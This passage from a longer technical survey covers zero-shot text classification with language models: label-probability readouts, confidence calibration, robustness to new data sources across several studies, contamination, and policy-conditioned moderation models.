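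### The cost of describing a label in words

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, study prediction with no labelled examples. Their theory concerns image classifiers such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a text for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the label whose text matches best.

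The theory compares two predictors. The direct predictor is the best possible estimate of the label from the image. The indirect predictor goes from the image to the captions it might have, and from each caption to a label:

indirect(x) = E[g(Z) | X = x]

X is the image, Z is a caption, and g(z) is the probability of the label given caption z, according to the developer's prompts. If images and captions are related in the same way in the task as in pretraining, the average squared gap between the two predictors is at most a constant times the sum of residual dependence and prompt bias.

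Residual dependence is the information an image gives about its label beyond what the caption gives. It is large if the labels are species but the captions contain only "a bird". Prompt bias is the average squared difference between g and the true probability of the label given the caption. Suppose a developer writes "a photo of a crane" for the bird, which makes g equal to 1 for any caption containing "crane". If only 30% of those captions describe the bird and the rest describe machines, the squared difference for them is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

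Error also comes from having only a finite number of pretraining pairs and prompts. More data reduces this estimation error but doesn't correct a description that means the wrong thing.

Mehta and Harchaoui tested the effect of prompt bias on ImageNet photographs that still had their original captions. They compared 18 standard templates with real captions taken from other images of the same class. The real captions worked better once there were about 10 per class, and results kept improving up to about 100. In one case, the real captions raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

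Most tasks have no such captions, so the researchers also had Llama 3 write descriptions of each class. On a dataset of textures, these descriptions raised the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five by nearly 20 percentage points for two of the three models. On 102 kinds of flower, however, a single template ending in "a type of flower" often did better than the longer generated descriptions.

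The theorem doesn't cover a language model that reads a definition, but a definition that omits an annotation convention, such as the forum's emoji rule, causes a similar bias.

### Three readouts and their errors

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Even if these probabilities favour the right label, a poor method of converting them into a label can pick the wrong one.

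One readout calculates the probability of each label in full. If label y consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and the program picks the label with the highest sum. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. Developers often compensate by dividing the sum by n, the number of tokens.

Dividing a label's log-probability by its length in tokens can replace one bias with another, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) show in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*. Suppose a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.10 and "Business" 0.05, then gives "&" 0.90 after "Business" and "Finance" 0.98 after "Business &". The full label "Business & Finance" has a probability of 0.044, which is lower than that of "Sports". After the division, the scores are −2.30 for "Sports"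 and −1.04 for "Business & Finance", so the longer label has the higher score. Its last two tokens are easy to predict from the first, so they raise the average without adding evidence about the text. On a Yahoo topic dataset, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often without the division, and "Business & Finance" too often with it.

Synonyms also split probability between them, so a wrong option can win. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If "PC" has a probability of 0.3 and "computer" has 0.2, but only "computer" is on the list of options, "computer" loses to a wrong option with 0.25. Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found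 that this does not always make the model more accurate.

A faster readout uses only the first token of each label. If q(y) is the probability of the token that begins label y, then

P(y | x) = q(y) / Σ q(y′)

where the sum covers all the labels. This fails for "very positive" and "very negative", which start with the same token. Developers can replace the labels with letters, or compare them at the first token where they differ. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, extend the second idea to any set of labels by arranging them in a tree that branches wherever they diverge. At each branch, the program divides the probability of a token by the total for all tokens that could continue a label:

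P(y | x) = Π [P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / Σ P(c | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

Here c stands for each permitted token. If "Sports" and "Business & Finance" are the only labels, "&" and "Finance" must follow "Business", so each contributes a factor of 1. The probability of "Sports" is then 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67.

Dividing by the total can hide that the model was unlikely to output any of the labels. First-token probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 also become 0.67 and 0.33, even if the model would almost certainly have begun with a refusal. The program can also look for the wrong tokens. Llama often answers "(B)", and its vocabulary includes "(B" as a single token. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that a readout that ignored such tokens differed from the generated answer on 6.9% of prompts, and on 19.7% after one kind of further training.

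*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful version. For each label, HIGH and LOW, the program adds up the probabilities of its different spellings, then compares the two totals. The researchers also checked that the two labels together had at least 98% of the probability on every prompt.

The third readout lets the model write its answer, then searches the text for a label. The program must look for "very positive" before "positive", because the longer label contains the shorter one. It must also handle answers that contain no valid label, although these are now rare. Among the Gemma 4 models that Cook and Song tested, the share of such answers fell from 0.22% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest.

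Developers can prevent invalid answers by blocking every token that doesn't continue a label. This forces the model to choose a label even when all the permitted tokens are very unlikely. On a dataset with 77 kinds of banking query, blocking corrected 1.66% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers but turned 11.59% from right to wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, it made almost no difference on any dataset.

### Correcting for label priors

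A model can favour some labels regardless of the text. For example, it may favour "good" over "atrocious" because "good" is a more common word. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It measures the preference by replacing the text with a content-free input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. It then divides each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the content-free input, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

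Suppose a model gives log-probabilities of −2.1 for "harmful" and −1.4 for "allowed" after a message:

| | Harmful | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Share of the two | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Share for an empty message | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First share divided by second | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| Corrected probability | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correction reverses the decision. With two labels, it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for "harmful" from 0.5 to 0.2, the share that "harmful" gets for the empty message. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several other corrections also amount to moving a cut-off and differ in where they put it. As long as the rest of the prompt stays the same, contextual calibration can't change which of two messages the model scores as more harmful. It can only catch more threats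 while raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms while missing more threats.

A better cut-off can still make a large difference. Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a dataset of news topics. On RTE, an inference dataset, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

The method assumes that an unbiased classifier would give every label the same probability for an empty input. That is questionable in moderation, because an empty message is harmless. A model that gives it an 80% chance of being allowed may not be biased, and correcting for this would make the classifier flag too many messages. Moderators who have some labelled messages can instead choose the cut-off by comparing the errors that different cut-offs produce on those messages.

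Contextual calibration can also fail badly when labels have several tokens. Short labels have high probabilities for an empty input, so dividing by those probabilities penalises short labels too much. In tests with five demonstrations per prompt, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that contextual calibration cut Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, from 0.83 to 0.01.

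Their own method divides by length and then corrects for the empty input. It reached 0.93 on DBpedia and raised the average over eight datasets from 0.54 to 0.64. On two datasets with only four or five labels, it did worse than no correction. Their prompts did not list the labels, and the researchers suggest that the demonstrations for those two datasets already showed the model every option. A prompt that lists its labels may therefore need less correction.

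### Confidence and calibration

The readout also determines how confident a classifier appears to be. Cook and Song compared 30 ways of getting a label and a confidence from the same 11 open models. They used five English datasets with 3 to 151 labels each, and zero-shot prompts that listed the permitted labels. They did not use step-by-step reasoning, which can change both a model's answer and its confidence.

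Besides accuracy, the table gives two measures of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and lower is better. The figures are averages over nine models, excluding the two small Llama models.

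| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states it in words, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Model states a percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Agreement among ten generated answers | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if its label is right | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Full probability of each label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
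| The same, divided by length | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Letters in place of labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

Stated confidence was the best calibrated when the models chose from five phrases, from "Not at all confident" (counted as 20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). But it was much worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both can be true because a model can be well calibrated even if it reports the same confidence for every answer.

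AUROC matters more than calibration for moderators who want to check the least certain decisions by hand. Poor calibration is also easier to fix. Temperature scaling divides the log-probabilities by a constant fitted on a small labelled set, which makes an overconfident model less confident. With two labels, it doesn't change the order of the messages. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to improve calibration but didn't test it.

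Dividing by length made almost no difference to accuracy here, although it had a clear effect in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's tests. This is likely because the prompts here listed the labels and the models are newer. In one of the exceptions, dividing by length reduced Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.51 when the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Each model received only one prompt wording per method and dataset, so small differences in the table may not hold for other wordings.

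Cook and Song also tested Jev, a commercial typed decision model. Models of this kind, first released in 2026, return a probability for each option of a question without generating text. Jev had an accuracy of 0.788, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. Gemma 4 31B was slightly more accurate, at 0.802, but its token probabilities were less calibrated, with an ECE of 0.190. With one readout, Qwen 3.5 9B was better calibrated than Jev, with an ECE of 0.053, but less accurate, at 0.751.

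Training on instructions may explain some of the overconfidence. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) compared models before and after such training, using the same plain prompt. Two instruction-trained Gemma models were overconfident by 15 and 23 percentage points, while the pretrained-only versions were not. In contrast, Qwen3.5-4B's overconfidence fell from 10.2 points to 0.8 after instruction training. Developers therefore need to check each model's calibration, and a correction fitted to one model may not suit another.

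## Accuracy on text from new sources

Trained classifiers learn shortcuts from labelled examples. Zero-shot prompted models are given no labelled examples, so they should lose less accuracy than trained classifiers on text from a new source. Experiments mostly confirm this when the trained classifier is feature-based or a small fine-tuned encoder. The results are less consistent when researchers fine-tune the same large model they prompt.

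### Effective robustness

The simplest way to measure the loss in accuracy is to subtract a classifier's accuracy on the new text from its accuracy on text like its training data (in-distribution accuracy). However, a classifier that guesses at random would show no loss by this measure.

A ratio can also make a poor classifier look good. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) divides a hate speech classifier's score on each new dataset by its score on the dataset it learned from. The score is AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. One encoder scored 0.15 on its own dataset and 0.29 on average elsewhere. Its average ratio was 194%, the highest in the study, although it scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing, on every dataset.

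Effective robustness avoids this problem by comparing a model with others that have the same in-distribution accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, define it as

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref(f) is the accuracy of model f on a reference dataset, and Acc_shift(f) is its accuracy on a different dataset. If f was trained on the reference dataset, β(Acc_ref(f)) is the value we would expect for Acc_shift(f). Researchers estimate the function β by testing many such models on both datasets. The results lie close to a straight line if they convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)).

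Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on a new dataset exceeds what its accuracy on the reference dataset predicts, so a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy. Suppose trained models that score 80% on the reference dataset usually score 60% on the new one, and those that score 65% usually score 45%. A model that scores 80% on the reference dataset and 70% on the new one then has an effective robustness of 10 points. A model that scores 65% and 58% has an effective robustness of 13 points, although it is less accurate on both datasets.

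### What fine-tuning did to CLIP

The case for zero-shot robustness became prominent in 2021 with the image classifier CLIP. CLIP's developers reasoned that a model can't exploit patterns found only in a dataset it wasn't trained on, but that it can still exploit patterns that its pretraining data share with the test images.

CLIP's developers tested it on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on seven related datasets. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the other datasets by up to 75%. The developers then fitted a logistic regression to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly.

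*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger drop in accuracy from fully fine-tuning a smaller version, CLIP ViT-B/32. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (photographs collected in the same way) | 55.9 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 69.3 | 57.0 |
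| ImageNet Sketch | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network got wrong) | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 48.7 | 44.2 |

Both columns come from the same network with the same pretraining, so size and pretraining data cannot explain the difference. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose creators copied ImageNet's collection procedure, and lowered it on the other four test sets. Much of what the network learned from fine-tuning was therefore specific to how ImageNet's photographs were chosen.

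The loss is avoidable, though. Wortsman and colleagues average the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α at 0.5, a larger CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and an average of 76.9% on the same five shifted sets. It beat the zero-shot model (76.6% and 73.4%) and the fine-tuned one (86.2% and 68.6%) on both measures. Kim and colleagues list four methods designed to preserve robustness, including this one. With ViT-B/32, all four beat the zero-shot model on the shifted sets, averaging between 51.6% and 54.3%.

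Tests on the reference dataset alone would not reveal the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. When Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet, the reference dataset, and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

### Question answering in 2022

A similar pattern appeared in text a year later. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. The reference dataset, SQuAD, has questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 included questions about news articles, Amazon reviews, medical papers and film plots.

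Among fully fine-tuned models, the score on SQuAD predicted the average score on other datasets. This relationship was the same across architectures and with two training methods designed to improve robustness. Zero-shot models and models prompted with demonstrations scored much higher on the other datasets than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

That did not make the prompted models more accurate on the new datasets. The best fine-tuned model scored about the same there as the best model prompted with demonstrations, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Prompting therefore reduced the drop in score from changing datasets, but a developer who cared only about the final score had little reason to prefer it with the models of 2022.

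The researchers also fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. More examples raised the score on SQuAD but lowered effective robustness, as CLIP's developers had found when they gave their model more ImageNet examples.

The size of the advantage depended on the dataset. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, GPT-J and OPT-175B were the only prompted models that kept their lead over the fine-tuned ones. On new Wikipedia articles, models of every kind did almost as well as on SQuAD, but this is a weak test of generalisation because SQuAD also comes from Wikipedia.

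### Exam questions, a worked example

*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a feature-based classifier, a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model. The task is to sort exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe the kind of thinking a question demands. The revised taxonomy has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

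The researchers used five datasets with 4,179 questions in total. People wrote the questions in four of them, and a language model wrote those in the fifth, Scaria. For each dataset, the researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the questions, then tested them on the remaining 20% and on the other four datasets.

Their feature-based classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes where the margin on either side is widest. Its features were TF-IDF values with extra weight for verbs, because verbs such as "list" or "design" often indicate the level. The encoder was BERT, and the prompted models were GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. This table shows weighted F1 for the two classifiers trained on the 1,200-question Gani dataset and for GPT-5 with no examples in the prompt.

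| | Gani | Yahya | Sangodiah | Mohammed | Scaria | Average without Gani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM trained on Gani | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| BERT trained on Gani | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

BERT scores highest on Gani and GPT-5 lowest, but on the other four datasets GPT-5 scores highest and the SVM lowest. Someone who tested only on Gani would have chosen BERT, whose score drops by about a third on questions from other sources.

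These figures also give a rough estimate of effective robustness. A straight line through the two trained classifiers' scores, converted as described above, predicts that a model scoring 0.75 on Gani would average 0.41 on the other datasets. GPT-5 averaged 0.74, so its effective robustness is about 0.33. Two classifiers are far too few to establish a trend, but a moderately different line would not close so large a gap.

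The result doesn't depend on the choice of Gani. The study trained two classifiers on each of five datasets and tested them on four new ones each time, giving 40 cross-dataset scores. Zero-shot GPT-5 beat 39 of them. The exception was BERT trained on Sangodiah, which scored 0.76 on Gani, compared with GPT-5's 0.75. The SVM trained on Sangodiah also did unusually well on Gani, scoring 0.70, slightly more than its 0.68 on Sangodiah itself. Faraji and colleagues suggest that the Sangodiah questions already cover the variety found in Gani. Across all the datasets, the SVM's score fell by an average of 0.25 and BERT's by 0.28 when they were tested on a new dataset.

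Despite its pretraining, BERT generalised worse than the SVM when labelled examples were scarce. The Mohammed dataset has only 126 questions, so about 100 were available for training. When trained on these, BERT averaged 0.38 on the other datasets and the SVM averaged 0.50.

Two kinds of distribution shift probably contribute to these losses. Questions differ between courses (covariate shift), and teachers disagree about levels, so the same question can have different correct labels in different datasets (a change in p(y|x)). "Explain how a pump works" may test understanding in one course but only memory in another, where the lecturer has already given the explanation. A trained classifier learns its own dataset's answer to such questions and applies it to other datasets. GPT-5 has not learned any one teacher's labelling habits, which helps it on new datasets but puts it at a disadvantage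 against a classifier tested on held-out questions from its own training dataset. In that test, BERT beat GPT-5 on four datasets and tied with it on Mohammed.

Faraji and colleagues also gave GPT-5 labelled examples, which raised its scores. With the best prompt, which contained up to ten questions per level selected by two experts and a list of typical verbs for each level, GPT-5 scored between 0.76 and 0.84. But the examples and verbs came from the dataset under test. An SVM trained on Gani and tested on Yahya uses no Yahya labels, whereas this prompt includes dozens, so only GPT-5's zero-shot scores can be fairly compared with those of classifiers trained on other datasets.

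For a fair test with demonstrations, the researchers would have to take them from Gani and test the model on the other datasets. The outcome is hard to predict because demonstrations from another domain can lower a prompted model's accuracy.

Because the datasets are small, the examples in the prompt may also have made up much of the test set. Ten examples for each of six levels make 60 questions, almost half of the Mohammed dataset. The paper reports that the models classified all questions in each dataset, and doesn't mention excluding the ones in the prompt. Copying their labels would have raised GPT-5's score a great deal, but ten random examples per level only raised it from 0.76 to 0.79 on Mohammed. Any leak therefore had a limited effect, and it can't have affected the zero-shot scores.

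### Hate speech across datasets

Girón and colleagues ran a similar test on hate speech, and the result was less favourable to prompting. They trained classifiers on each of three datasets, Measuring Hate Speech (about 39,600 texts, with a broad definition of hate speech), HateXplain (social media posts) and Stormfront (text from a white supremacist forum). They then tested each classifier on the other two datasets and on ETHOS and HateCheck.

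The table gives AUC for BERT and for prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Every column except the first shows averages over the four datasets not used for training. The last column gives results for a hybrid method that combines prompting with a small trained classifier.

| Training dataset | BERT, same dataset | BERT | Gemma, prompted directly | Gemma, fine-tuned | Gemma, checklist |
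|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.883 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.746 | 0.862 | 0.846 |

Prompted Gemma beat BERT on the new datasets in all three rows, although BERT was better on the data it was trained on. But two other encoders, DeBERTa trained on Measuring Hate Speech and RoBERTa trained on Stormfront, matched Gemma.

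The comparison between the two versions of Gemma is more damaging to the case for prompting, because fine-tuning on a single dataset made Gemma better on datasets it was not fine-tuned on. The study tested eight language models with three training datasets, and the fine-tuned model had the higher average in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Mistral 24B, which averaged 0.658 when fine-tuned on HateXplain and 0.803 when prompted.

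One likely reason is that these datasets have more in common than the exam datasets do. Their definitions of hate speech differ on borderline cases, but thousands of labelled texts from one dataset still show what annotators usually mean by the term. The direct prompt conveyed much less, because it contained only a request for a yes or no answer, with no examples.

The scoring may also have disadvantaged the prompted models. The researchers measured the probability of "Yes" after the model had written a justification, when that probability is often close to 0 or 1. This leaves little information for ranking texts, and AUC depends entirely on ranking.

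The checklist in the last column is the paper's own method. It replaces the question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, such as whether the text dehumanises its target and whether the speaker endorses the message or quotes it. The model answers each one separately, and a small decision tree, trained on a labelled dataset, turns the ten answers into a label. For six of the eight models, the checklist gave a higher AUC than direct prompting on all five datasets.

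The checklist is closer to a feature-based classifier than to a purely prompted method, because its tree learns from labels. Its features are a language model's answers instead of word counts. With Gemma's answers, a tree trained on HateXplain averaged 0.883 on new datasets, compared with BERT's 0.688. This suggests that learned weights or rules can transfer well if the features describe what the text means, and that much of the trouble ordinary feature-based classifiers have with new sources comes from their features.

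### Court decisions before and during a war

Later text from the same institution can also count as a new source. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, predicted the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases from the text of the decisions, using logistic regression on TF-IDF values for words and word pairs. A classifier trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 lost 27.9 percentage points of accuracy on decisions from 2022 to 2026.

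After Russia's full-scale invasion, cases of desertion and draft evasion surged, and new laws created offences such as collaboration with the enemy. A classifier trained on earlier decisions has no learned weight for words that never appeared in them. Transfer from wartime decisions to earlier ones was 14.6 points better than the reverse. Wartime courts still heard ordinary civil and criminal cases, so a classifier trained on their decisions had seen much of the older vocabulary.

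Ovcharov also prompted seven language models, which identified the outcome correctly in 86.8% to 96.0% of cases without being given examples. The models classified a separate set of 273 decisions, with a different list of labels and no comparison between periods, so these figures can't show that prompted models lose less accuracy over time. The court had granted the claim in 84.2% of these decisions, so always answering "granted" would have been nearly as accurate as the weakest model. The best model, Nemotron Super 3, had also decided the correct label when Ovcharov's other two sources disagreed, which may have raised its score. The study is good evidence that word-based classifiers lose accuracy over time, but it doesn't show how much better a prompted model would do.

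### Contamination and broad coverage

A dataset that was not used to train a classifier may still have been in a language model's pretraining data. If that data included the test questions and their labels, the model could have memorised some answers. This problem, called contamination, would make the model seem to generalise better than it does.

Contamination could have affected the exam study. All five datasets come from papers published between 2012 and 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and Faraji and colleagues did not test for it. There is little sign of it in the scores. A model that had memorised most of the labels should score far above 0.75, and it should score higher on the older datasets, which have had more time to spread across the web. Zero-shot GPT-5 scored 0.75 on both the 2012 dataset and the 2024 one. Memorisation may still have added a little to each score, but it would have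 to add 0.27 to explain the lead over the SVM trained on Gani.

CLIP's developers checked for contamination by searching the pretraining images for near-copies of the test images in 35 datasets, and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They then compared accuracy on all test images with accuracy on those without a copy. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest increase was 0.6. This suggests that contamination barely inflated CLIP's accuracy, but it is less reassuring about language models, because the text that accompanied a copied image often didn't reveal the answer, whereas public text datasets usually contain the labels next to the texts.

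Even if the pretraining data contained none of the test items, it may have covered the subject thoroughly. The web contains many guides to Bloom's taxonomy, often listing typical verbs for each level. GPT-5 has almost certainly processed such guides, as well as exam questions from thousands of courses, so questions from an unfamiliar university are hardly a new kind of text for it.

CLIP read digitally rendered text well because its pretraining data contained a lot of it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it reached only 88% accuracy, and a logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. CLIP's developers searched the pretraining data and found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP had avoided the problem of brittle generalisation rather than solved it, by training on such varied data that most test images were familiar. The theorem by Saunshi and colleagues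 implies a similar limit for language models, since its guarantee weakens as the task's texts become rarer in pretraining.

If a model does well only because of contamination, meaning it has memorised the test set, its score is useless to anyone with other texts. But a model with broad coverage, which has processed many similar texts, should also do well on a forum's new messages, provided they are in ordinary language. The advantage could shrink or disappear on a company's internal codes, slang newer than the model, or other material that rarely reaches the web. Naive Bayes has beaten a language model on a task with less contamination.

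Researchers could separate these explanations by testing models on private texts or on texts written after the pretraining data ended. Neither Faraji and colleagues nor Girón and colleagues did this, so their results provide evidence about new datasets on familiar subjects, but little evidence about subjects that are new to the model.

### Matching the model and the number of examples

The exam study compares GPT-5 with BERT, a far smaller and older network. Earlier studies made similar comparisons, such as one between GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and a RoBERTa model about 500 times smaller. Any better result on text from new sources could therefore come from the model's size rather than from prompting.

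In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues removed this difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They gave each of seven OPT models, with between 125 million and 30 billion weights, 16 labelled examples, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, these were natural language inference examples from the datasets RTE and MNLI. To test the models under distribution shift, they used the part of HANS in which the two sentences share all their words.

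The table shows the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus that of the prompted model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at two sizes and about equal at the largest. It was also better at most sizes of Pythia, another family of models. For the larger OPT models, accuracy on HANS rose further as the number of fine-tuning examples increased from 16 to 128.

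This result and Awadalla and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning examples reduced robustness can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Effective robustness can fall while accuracy on new data rises, if that rise is smaller than the trend predicts from the gain in accuracy on the training source. The studies also used different tasks and models.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about current prompted models. OPT and Pythia were not trained on written instructions, and prompting them barely worked. With two possible labels and text from the same source as the examples, even the 30-billion-weight model averaged only 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, so there was little accuracy to carry over to new text. HANS also tests resistance to just one shortcut, relying on shared words, and was not collected from a new natural source. Results on a second task,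 recognising paraphrases, were uninformative because most models did worse than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

The fine-tuned models' accuracy on HANS also fluctuated during training, so the results depended on which version of the weights the researchers kept. Only the largest models did well on HANS when the researchers chose the version that did best on the training source, but smaller models did well too when they chose by HANS score. Fifty labelled examples from the new dataset were enough to tell good versions from bad ones, but a developer who has no examples from the new source can't make that check.

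Despite these limits, the objection is a serious one, because the hate speech study supports it with newer models and natural text. Changing a model's weights does not in itself make it generalise worse. CLIP lost accuracy on most of its shifted datasets, while most of the language models in *xList-Hate* gained. The outcome depends on how similar the training data are to the new data and on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

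The objection does not weaken the comparison with feature-based classifiers. An SVM on word counts has no pretraining, so it cannot be matched to GPT-5 in size and pretraining. The knowledge GPT-5 gained in pretraining is the most likely reason it scored about 0.75 on every dataset but one. Prompting made that knowledge usable without any labelled questions, whereas fine-tuning would have required labels from at least one course.

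## What written instructions and definitions change

Moderators can change a prompted model's rule by editing a sentence of the prompt, without labelling new examples. This only works if the model applies the sentence. If it relies mostly on the label name, a careful definition of THREAT has little effect.

### A policy in every request

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take a written policy and a text to judge, and return a decision with their reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with OpenAI's older moderation classifiers, which learned from thousands of texts labelled under a fixed policy. Those classifiers have to infer the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common, because they never receive the policy itself.

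The new models also needed training, but in how to apply policies in general. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching human experts' judgements under a policy.

The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The table also shows F1 scores on two public moderation datasets. All figures are percentages.

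| | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3% understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because a text counts as correct only if the model is right under every policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each text. If there were ten and errors under them were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. With five, it would be about 86%.

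The lead over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, is only 3.1 points. The lead over gpt-oss-120b is 13.8 points, which suggests that training can improve how well a model applies a written policy. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with OpenAI's own policies, since the company wrote the ones in the test and probably those in the training data.

OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it publishes no figures for this comparison. Reasoning about a policy is also slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, and the company often uses small trained classifiers to select which content to send to the larger model. Prompted models in general can also be swayed by instructions in the text they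 are judging.

### Does the model use the definition?

Changing one clause of a definition can change a model's answer. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) compares the Global Terrorism Database's definition with a stricter version that counts assassinations only when the target dies. On one text, all three models tested answered "include" under the first definition and "exclude" under the second, and their explanations for excluding it named the clause about the target's death.

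The researchers picked that text as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A consistency check on the assassination texts is more informative. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the original one, so to be consistent, a model that includes a text under the stricter definition must also include it under the original. The models did so for 90.4% to 95.5% of these texts, which means they were mostly consistent but contradicted themselves in up to one case in ten.

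Most tests can't show whether a model uses a definition, because the label name leads to the same answer. Suppose a company sorts support tickets and defines "billing" as invoices, payments and refunds. A model that ignores the definition will still do well. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) separates the effects of the name and the definition. It studies four open typed decision models that work like Jev, three from the LAYA family and one called VON. All are small, with 322 to 421 million weights.

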